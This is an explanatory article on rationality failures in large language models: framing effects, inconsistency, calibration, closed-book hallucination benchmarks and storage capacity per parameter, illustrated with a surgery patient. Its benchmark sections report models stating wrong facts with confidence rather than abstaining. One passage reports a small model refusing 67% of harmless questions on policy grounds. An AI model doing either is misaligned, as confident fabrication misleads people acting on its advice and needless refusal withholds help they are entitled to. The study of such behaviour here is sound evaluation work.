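# Knowledge gaps, inconsistent answers and framing effects in large language models

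## What rationality asks of a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then tune it to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT runs on an LLM. People ask LLMs about symptoms, contracts and savings and act on the replies, so they need a way to tell when to trust a reply. Three weaknesses make replies less reliable. A model has only some of the information its users ask for, it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and its answer can change when a user rewords the question without changing the facts.

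In their survey *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) grouped these weaknesses as failures of rationality. They wrote that a single LLM shows "bounded knowledge, inconsistent responses, and susceptibility to biases and framing effects". (A framing effect is a change in a choice or judgement caused by how someone describes equivalent information.) They attributed these weaknesses to the model relying solely on what it learned from text and lacking "real-world grounding and feedback mechanisms", and argued for adding tools and combining several models. Calling a model irrational is a stronger criticism than calling it mistaken. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how a model produces an answer and what we can reasonably expect of something that works that way.

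### How a model produces an answer

Training usually has two stages, which *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) describes for non-specialists. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in text from books, articles, Wikipedia and other web pages. A token is a unit of text about as long as a word or part of one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Whatever the model retains about surgery is stored in these weights, not in a table of facts. The facts it can produce from them without search, documents or tools are its parametric knowledge.

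The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and developers use the ratings to train a separate reward model, whose scores guide further changes to the original model's weights.

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation succeeds in 90 of 100 patients, and she asks the model whether to have it. The model assigns a probability to every token that could begin the reply, for example 60% to "Yes", 30% to "No" and 10% to "Perhaps". One token is then picked, a step called decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line on which each token takes up a length equal to its probability. The program adds the token that the dart hits to the text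 and repeats the process for the next one, so a "No" picked by chance at the start affects everything that follows.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the program picks a token at random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the patient's three openings have probabilities of roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 2, they have 47%, 33% and 19%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, which makes the choice deterministic but doesn't guarantee the most likely whole answer. Temperature alone leaves every token some chance of being picked, so other settings remove the least probable tokens before the random choice.

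*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature does not change the model's knowledge. It only affects how widely decoding samples from a distribution the model has already produced, so a low temperature can make the advice repeatable without making it right. If "No" were the most likely opening but wrong, greedy decoding would select it every time.

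*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) describes reasoning models as LLMs that developers have trained further, by reinforcement learning, to generate long traces of intermediate steps before a final answer. Conversational models answer directly, without this training. Reasoning models do markedly better at mathematics, logic and programming, though researchers disagree on whether the traces amount to true reasoning.

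A model's written reasoning is also sampled at random, so two runs can reason in different directions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about an unknown, such as whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, then asked the model for a probability several times from the end of each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case.

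### Four conditions

Drawing on the study of human decisions, Jiang and colleagues set out four conditions that a rational agent must meet. They call these conditions "necessary, though not sufficient", so an agent that meets all four may still fail to be rational in some other way.

Information grounding requires an agent to base its decisions on physical and factual reality. Logical consistency requires the agent to avoid contradicting itself, draw conclusions that follow from its premises, and make the same decision when a problem is restated in an equivalent form. Invariance from irrelevant context requires that irrelevant details not change the decision. Orderability of preference requires that the agent can rank its options and choose the one with the best expected outcome.

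The patient's question can go wrong against each of them.

| Failure | Condition it breaks | What the patient would see |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a false or unsupported statement presented as fact | Information grounding | The model gives a complication rate for her hospital that no source supports |
| Run-to-run variation: different answers to an identical prompt | Logical consistency | It recommends the operation in the morning and advises against it in the evening |
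| Wording sensitivity: different answers to prompts that mean the same | Logical consistency | "Should I have it?" brings a yes, and "Is having it the right decision?" a no |
| Clashing answers to separate questions | Logical consistency | It puts the chance of success at 90% and, when she asks later, the chance of failure at 25% |
| Framing effect | Logical consistency | It favours surgery when she writes that 90 of 100 operations succeed, and not when she writes that 10 of 100 fail |
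| Sway from irrelevant details | Invariance from irrelevant context | The advice changes after she mentions what day of the week it is |
| Unstable ranking | Orderability of preference | It prefers surgery to physiotherapy, physiotherapy to waiting, and waiting to surgery |

The framing row is a version for surgery of an effect that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in people in 1981.

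Orderability, the demand that an agent be able to compare every pair of options, is the most open to dispute of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of reason. A model that declines to rank surgery against waiting without information about the patient's pain is not making a mistake. A circular ranking is a problem, because whichever option the model picks, it ranks another higher. According to the same entry, though, preferences that conflict at different times do not show a conflict at any one time, since people change their minds. That defence is weaker for a model with fixed weights that receives the same prompt twice, because it has learned nothing in between.

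Experiments on how often models break the conditions have given different results over time. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models of that period a set of tasks from cognitive psychology. The models often went wrong in ways that people do not, and their answers varied so much that the researchers count the inconsistency as a further layer of irrationality. A year later, in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider set of tests on models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They reported high rationality overall, with larger models doing better. I would not read the later results as refuting the earlier ones.

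Part of the score comes from questionnaires designed for people, with items about, for example, how much the respondent enjoys thinking. A model's answers to such items are weak evidence of how it would advise a patient.

### Fitting together and fitting the world

Information grounding concerns how a model's answers relate to the world, while logical consistency concerns how they relate to one another. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond made this distinction for research on human judgement. He called the fit between a judgement and the fact it is about "correspondence", and the consistency of a person's judgements with one another "coherence". Philosophers treat a lack of coherence as a standard case of irrationality. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has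 overcooked the eggs.

Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, recounts Hammond's argument that people often look incompetent by tests of coherence and well adapted by tests of correspondence. A language model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. If it gave every operation a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, it would never contradict itself but would badly mislead patients. It would be far more useful if it gave the right figure nine times in ten, even though its answers would be incoherent. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, reviews research on human rules of thumb suggesting that greater coherence does not always bring greater correspondence. Dunwoody also cites the physician Thomas Tape's argument that many medical treatments survive because they make theoretical sense, despite evidence against them.

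A large practical advantage of coherence tests is that they need no answer key. If the model tells the patient that the chance of success is 90% and the chance of failure is 25%, she can see that at least one figure is wrong, even if she doesn't know which. Part of her question has no answer key at all, because whether relief from pain is worth weeks of recovery depends on what she values. A preference cannot be true or false in the way a complication rate can.

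Passing such a test proves little about whether a model's answers are correct, since answers that agree may all be wrong. Accuracy scores can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of card fraud. If fewer than 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a method that labels every transaction legitimate is more than 97% accurate but detects no fraud. A model that recommended surgery to every patient could also score well if most of the patients in the test stood to benefit from it.

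Polonioli objects that later writers have stretched Hammond's terms, so that "correspondence" now covers speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success. Polonioli proposes asking instead whether behaviour follows rules or achieves goals. The objection is fair for the psychology literature, but Hammond's narrow senses are clear enough for factual questions to a model.

### Ignorance and overclaiming

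It would be odd to call a surgeon irrational for not having read a trial published this morning. The economist Herbert Simon built a theory on this idea in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists had assumed an agent with wide knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best available action. Simon wanted a standard compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, an idea now known as bounded rationality. His example was chess, where sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but a player who looks only for lines that lead to clearly won positions may need to examine fewer than 100. Simon also allowed that some of the limits lie inside the organism. The capacity of a language model's weights is a limit of this kind.

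By this standard, lacking a fact is not a failure of rationality. Suppose the model's training text contained nothing about results at the patient's hospital. If the model replies that it does not know (abstention), it has asserted nothing unsupported and contradicted nothing. If it replies that the complication rate there is 2.3%, it has violated the grounding condition. Its knowledge is the same in both cases. Jiang and colleagues conflate missing knowledge with unsupported assertion when they write that limited storage leads models to hallucinate under uncertainty. Limited storage explains why the model lacks the figure, but not why it supplies one anyway. Guessing is not always a fault, however. A patient who must decide today may want a rough estimate, and the model can give one if it labels it as an estimate.

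The harder case is a model that gives no sign of doubt because nothing in it registers any. To separate this from bluffing, one needs a measure of confidence that does not depend on the model's own description of it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose one. Ask whether a statement is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and divide by the total for assenting and dissenting together:

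credence = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

With "Yes" at 60% and "No" at 30%, the model's credence that the patient should have the operation is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The calculation leaves out the remaining 10%, for "Perhaps", because that answer expresses neither assent nor dissent. If the model then says it is certain, its stated confidence exceeds its credence, and according to Hofweber and colleagues this mismatch is arguably itself a breach of coherence. If a model instead has a credence of 0.99 in something false and says it is certain, its words match its credence, and the fault is one of correspondence. Over many questions, this fault shows up as poor calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

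By the same arithmetic, run-to-run variation can reflect a model's uncertainty. A model with a credence of 0.67 will say "No" in a third of the replies that open with "Yes" or "No". That much doubt may be reasonable, but a patient who asks once gets a flat answer with no sign of it.

### Whether a text predictor can be irrational

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, which fails to meet the norms of reason, from the arational, to which those norms do not apply. Their example of the arational is a toaster, which is faulty if it burns the bread but not irrational. They then set out a case that language models are arational too. A belief is defective if it is false, but pretraining selects a model's internal states only for how well they help to predict text. A state that represented the world falsely but predicted the text well would not be defective. On this argument, even if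 the model contains a representation of the world, none of its states is a belief, so it has nothing to be rational about. The training text also contradicts itself, so it is hard to see why a faithful model of that text should be consistent.

They reply that the argument holds for models that have only been through pretraining. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, and when it does, representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, which may count as beliefs. Norms of coherence then apply too, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They concede that this reply has a weak point, since raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

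On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder took this behavioural approach with nine models. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then checked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did much worse for weaker models.

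Some requests presented the same decision in three equivalent ways. A model might have to act if the probability exceeded one third, decide whether to take a bet that won two points or lost one, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Among the three models whose results the paper plots, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B changed their threshold for acting depending on the presentation, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, largely did not. This is evidence of coherence in yes-or-no problems, but a coherent belief can still be false. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

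The patient does not have to settle that dispute to judge whether the advice is reliable. Advice that reverses when "90 succeed" becomes "10 fail" is unreliable in the same way as a thermometer that gives two readings for the same bath. She can act on only one of the two answers, and she has no basis in her condition for choosing between them.

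## Measuring what a model knows and whether it admits what it does not

A patient who gets a complication rate from a model cannot tell whether the model retained the figure from its training text or made it up, but she can look up how the model performs on questions with known answers. She would benefit from knowing the model's coverage of surgery, which is the share of surgical questions it can answer correctly from its weights alone, and how often it answers that it does not know the rest. Researchers measure both with a closed-book test, in which the model has no search engine, documents or other tools.

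### How a closed-book test works

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched one such test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. To build it, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from facts in authoritative publications in each field. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

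Much of the work is making sure each question has only one right answer. Many cases fit the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depends on remembering a particular web page rather than knowing Python. The agent also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the final set difficult.

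The test gives the model a question and an instruction to reply with only the answer or to make clear that it does not know. The instruction includes the words "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Without this instruction, a guess would be hard to interpret, because guessing makes sense in most exams.

A second model then grades the reply against a reference answer, using four classes. In one question, the tested model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a table to be certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

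### Three scores from one set of replies

Let N be the number of questions, c the number of correct replies and w the number of wrong ones. The remaining replies are partially correct or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues compute three scores:

accuracy = c / N

net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

hallucination rate = w / (N − c)

Accuracy measures how many of the test's questions the model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

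In the launch results, Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Measured by accuracy, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had more knowledge (39%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly. Those wrong answers made up about 49% of the whole test, so its net score was about −10.

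Those models are now old, and scores have risen a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place, with a hallucination rate even higher than GPT-5's. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Artificial Analysis concluded that the model covered more facts but was as likely to guess as before. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported a gain in knowledge, with Gemini 3 Pro making 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book part of its FACTS tests. Artificial Analysis later recorded the highest net score on the original AA-Omniscience, 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

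In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The company removed questions that models had come to answer too easily, along with 600 it had already published, then added new questions and repaired ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because of these changes, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

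Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum reasoning setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly and abstained or was partially correct on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

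The same arithmetic gives the breakdown for other models. The last column shows each model's wrong answers as a share of its right and wrong answers combined.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% | 46% |
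| GPT-5 (high), original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. There are fewer of these questions as a model learns more, so the rate can be high even for the most knowledgeable model. Fable 5.2 has only 21 in every 100, and they are the hardest ones for it. If it answers 12 of them wrongly, its hallucination rate is 57%, although it answers only 12% of all questions wrongly. Someone who mistook the rate for the chance that an answer is wrong would choose Haiku over Fable 5.2 and get far more wrong answers.

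Models that know less can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among models whose weights are public, so LFM3-1.7B probably knows few of the answers and gets its low rate by declining most questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the two lowest rates, both 4%. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less has an accuracy of at most about 65%, so both know less of this material than Fable 5.2, but they are far less likely to give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one.

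Fable 5.2's entry is labelled "Default Fallback", which means that its score may include answers from more than one model. Anthropic sends some of the messages flagged by its safety filters to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its main set of benchmarks on the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions.

### When a guess is worth making

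The net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. This weighting is a value judgment, and a different weighting can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − p(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q(1 + p) is greater than p, which means

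q > p / (1 + p)

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. With no penalty it is zero, so a model should always guess, and ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing. With p = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, it is 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use p = 0.5, which would lower the break-even confidence to a third.

The two versions of Fable that preceded 5.2 illustrate the p = 1 threshold. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy on the original test rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. A user who minds wrong answers more than missing ones would prefer the older model, though a comparison by accuracy alone favours the newer one.

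For the patient deciding on an operation, a wrong complication rate could easily do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. At that penalty (p = 9), the break-even confidence is 90%. If Fable 5.2 behaved as it did in the test, it would score 79 − (9 × 12) = −29, below the zero that a program gets for declining every question. Its score turns negative once the penalty passes about 6.6. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero at p = 9 if its accuracy were above about 26%.

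The score of −29 rests on the strong assumption that the model's behaviour would not change with the penalty. The test tells the model that a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance, but not how much worse. A model told that the penalty was 9 might hold back more. If it withheld 14 of its 79 right answers and 9 of its 12 wrong ones, it would score 65 − 27 = 38. This would require good calibration, because the model would have to identify which of its answers had less than a 90% chance of being right. The −29 is therefore a reason not to rely on the model's default behaviour where errors are heavily penalised, but it does not show how well the model could do with a stricter instruction.

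### Questions with no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the benchmark cannot show directly what a model does when a question has none. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes 960 answerable questions, mostly from general knowledge, science and medicine, with 240 that have no supportable answer. Some of the 240 concern invented things, such as the artist of a mural in the civic hall of "Alderport". Others leave out a fact needed to answer, as when a case note lists two possible diagnoses but no final assessment. The researchers set aside a tenth of the items for development and tested nine open models of up to 24 billion parameters on the rest.

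Alibaba's Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B struck the best balance, abstaining on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones, though it got only 48% of the answerable ones right. Abstention rates can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Meta's Llama-3-8B abstained on just 11% of the unanswerable questions. With a shorter version of the same instruction, it abstained on 73% of them, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%.

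Refusing to answer is also different from not knowing. The small Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67% of the questions on policy grounds, though they were harmless. Counting those refusals as honest admissions of ignorance would have made the model look cautious when it was malfunctioning. The models' stated confidence was also poor. For five of the nine, including the best two, it differed from their actual accuracy by 42 to 57 percentage points on average. None of those five could use its stated confidence to apply a 90% threshold. These are small models, six of the nine date from before 2025, and Meng and colleagues switched off the reasoning stage where there was one, so the results are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

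Meng and colleagues also found a flaw in their test. They trained a simple program to tell the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones using only their words and letter patterns. Given one question of each kind, it picked out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" helped it identify the invented questions. A model that abstains on these questions may be reacting to their odd style, and could still make up an answer when a patient asks an ordinary-sounding question about her own hospital.

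### Longer answers

People rarely ask a model for just a single number, and *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests answers of about 200 words. Its program picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entities, and asks the model for an overview that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. A first check compares the reply with the entity's description to see whether the model is describing the right entity. A second check looks for each of the three facts.

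Across 25 models from 2024 and 2025, larger models made far fewer errors of the first kind. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 55% of the replies in which they attempted an answer, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. Errors of detail fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Around 40% of replies from the stronger models had exactly one of the three facts wrong. Such an error is hard to catch because a reader who recognises most of the reply as true has little reason to check the rest.

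Part of that 27% may not be hallucination, however, because the second check also counts a fact as wrong if the model leaves it out. An omission does not mislead a reader in the way a false birthplace does. The scoring of abstention is also open to question, because a reply that declines to answer earns one of the three available points. A program that always declined would score about 33% before the adjustment for difficulty, higher than six of the 25 models. Several models declined often, including GPT-5 mini (50% of questions) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). GPT-5 declined only 10% and had the highest score, 65.6%.

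Abstention still prevents errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave a recognisable description of the entity in 38.8% of replies. Llama declined most of the other questions and described the wrong thing in 30% of its replies, while Gemma almost never declined and described the wrong thing in 59%.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. That date can be long before the model's release. Robertson and colleagues list a cutoff of October 2024 for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. If surgeons revised their guidance on an operation in June 2026, Opus 5 without a search tool can only offer the old guidance.

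AA-Omniscience reveals little about this weakness, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested it directly by giving 14 models 3,000 questions in four equal groups: events after each model's cutoff, invented people and things, obscure but true facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. The models correctly answered 4.8% of the questions about later events and 23.6% of those about obscure facts without hedging. The first figure is expected to be low, and how often a model holds back on questions of these kinds matters more to a user.

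The models differed widely in how often they made flat false statements. Across all four groups of questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 11% of questions and Claude 5 Sonnet on 16%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4-mini and 65% for the older GPT-4o mini. Models that did well on invented things also tended to do well on later events and obscure facts, but these results were a poor predictor of how they did on the blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents. A model that admits when a figure is missing from a hospital letter may therefore still invent one when the patient asks without providing the letter.

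Şenol and colleagues discarded any reply for which a model had used reasoning tokens, so their results apply to models answering directly. The same model might abstain more or less often with reasoning turned on.

### Fields, languages and regions

An overall score also hides differences between subjects. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. In Know2Guess, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly or abstained properly on 72% of commonsense questions but only 25% of medical ones.

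Scores become less certain as a benchmark's questions are divided into smaller groups. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions over 42 topics, or about 71 per topic on average. If a model gets 79% of 71 questions right, the margin of error from chance alone is nine or ten percentage points in either direction, compared with about one and a half points over all 3,000 questions. A five-point difference between two models on a medical topic may therefore be due to chance.

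There is much less evidence on languages and regions. The original AA-Omniscience questions are all in English, and many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation. Know2Guess and the questions from Şenol and colleagues are also in English. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata under-represents entities from outside the English-speaking world, so even a random sample from it covers well-documented places more heavily.

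Artificial Analysis runs a separate test in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. It has about 400 questions per language, each with four options, so random guessing would get a quarter right, and a model gains nothing by admitting that it does not know. A good result in Yoruba would show that the model can work in the language, but not how often it invents an answer when a user in Ibadan asks about a local hospital. None of the closed-book tests described here measures that.

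### Faults in the questions and the grading

Using a model to write the questions makes a large test affordable, but the questions may favour related models. GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the original AA-Omniscience set, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could suit other GPT-5 models. The launch results show little sign of a large advantage, since GPT-5 scored well below zero.

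Choosing questions because models fail them is a more serious problem. First, the resulting accuracy does not estimate how much of a field a model knows. The agent had set out to make the questions hard, so GPT-5's 39% does not mean that it knew 39% of law or medicine. Second, the filter tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong and the question looks difficult. Suppose that 2 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong reference answer and the filter keeps the 20 that models fail. Both faulty questions survive and make up 10% of the test. Version 1.1 corrected some faulty questions, but any that remain account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for a quarter of Fable 5.2's apparent errors.

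Leaked questions would distort the scores in the opposite direction, because a model could memorise the answers in training. There is little sign of this so far in version 1.1. When it launched, the average difference between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions was 0.2 points.

The grader also makes mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders, but they gave it inconsistent instructions. They told it to accept 100.2 million where the reference was 100 million, but to mark 28.1 million as only partially correct where the reference was 28 million. They also told it to accept 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73 metres. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an earlier change of graders across several of its tests, in August 2026, raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely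 the same.

Longer answers are harder to grade. In KGHaluBench, the automatic check on whether a reply described the right entity agreed with human judges 79% of the time, and the check on individual facts agreed 88% of the time. Errors of that size could entirely account for a gap of a few points between two models. Şenol and colleagues had two people label 560 replies without seeing the automatic labels, and found that the automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models. The real gap between Claude 4.5 Haiku (11%) and GPT-4o mini (65%) is therefore probably smaller than measured.

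## Why models lack facts, fail to recall them and guess

Suppose the patient asks about the complication rate at her hospital and the model replies 2.3%, when the hospital's published figure is 4.1%. The model's weights may not contain the figure, or they may contain it but her question failed to bring it out. Either way, the model could have replied that it did not know, so its guess needs a separate explanation. These causes have different remedies. A larger model can store more facts but may still fail to recall them, and a model that stores and recalls more may still guess at the rest.

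### How much a model can store

Information theory measures knowledge in bits. Identifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used this measure to study how much knowledge language models store. The researchers invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A birth date takes about 16 bits because there were 67,200 possible dates. The other four facts take seven or eight bits each, for a total of about 47 bits per person. Because the values are random, a model can't infer them from other information and has to store them.

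Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and measured how well each model reproduced the facts. From that they calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored, and divided it by the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Across many sizes and designs, the result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training.

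At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the five facts about some 300 million people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is also more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but they base this on a rough guess about how much knowledge those sources' 20.5 billion words contain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it from memory. As they added data, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with a different set-up. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026),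 in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, and found slightly more than 2 bits per parameter for their larger sets.

| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact met 1,000 times | Invented biographies | 2 | 14 billion bits |
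| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact met 100 times | Invented biographies | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random data | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.8 | 5.5 billion bits |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 | 14 to 15 billion bits |

The figure depends on the data and the training, so the calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model gives only an order of magnitude. Basareh and colleagues also dispute that the number of facts grows in simple proportion to the network's size. They found that, excluding the table of numbers that represent the tokens, the network needed fewer parameters per fact as the set of facts grew. However, that table held 99% of all the parameters in their largest experiment, and they tested at most about 50,000 facts.

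Ordinary training is also much less favourable than these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, the model's capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Capacity also fell, to 0.7 bits per parameter, when they compressed a trained model to four bits per weight, as operators do to save memory. A compressed copy of a model may therefore store fewer facts than the original.

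### Obscure facts and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) measured how knowledge of real facts grows with model size. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the year a university, museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. The tiers are based on which of six models, ordered by size, can answer a question. For example, a question belongs in the second tier if Qwen 2.5 7B can answer it but Qwen 2.5 0.5B cannot. The seventh tier contains questions that even the largest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cannot answer.

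After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, and a doubling adds about 5. Li devised the test to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, and its estimates have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction.

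Li's choice of questions makes the fit look somewhat better than it should. Li dropped any question that a smaller model on the ladder answered but a larger one missed, which removed about 15% of the candidate questions and favoured those that larger models are more likely to answer. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that other researchers built without such a ladder, gives a similar result, but with only ten open models. Larger models may also train on more text, and the fit does not separate the effect of size from the effect of extra text.

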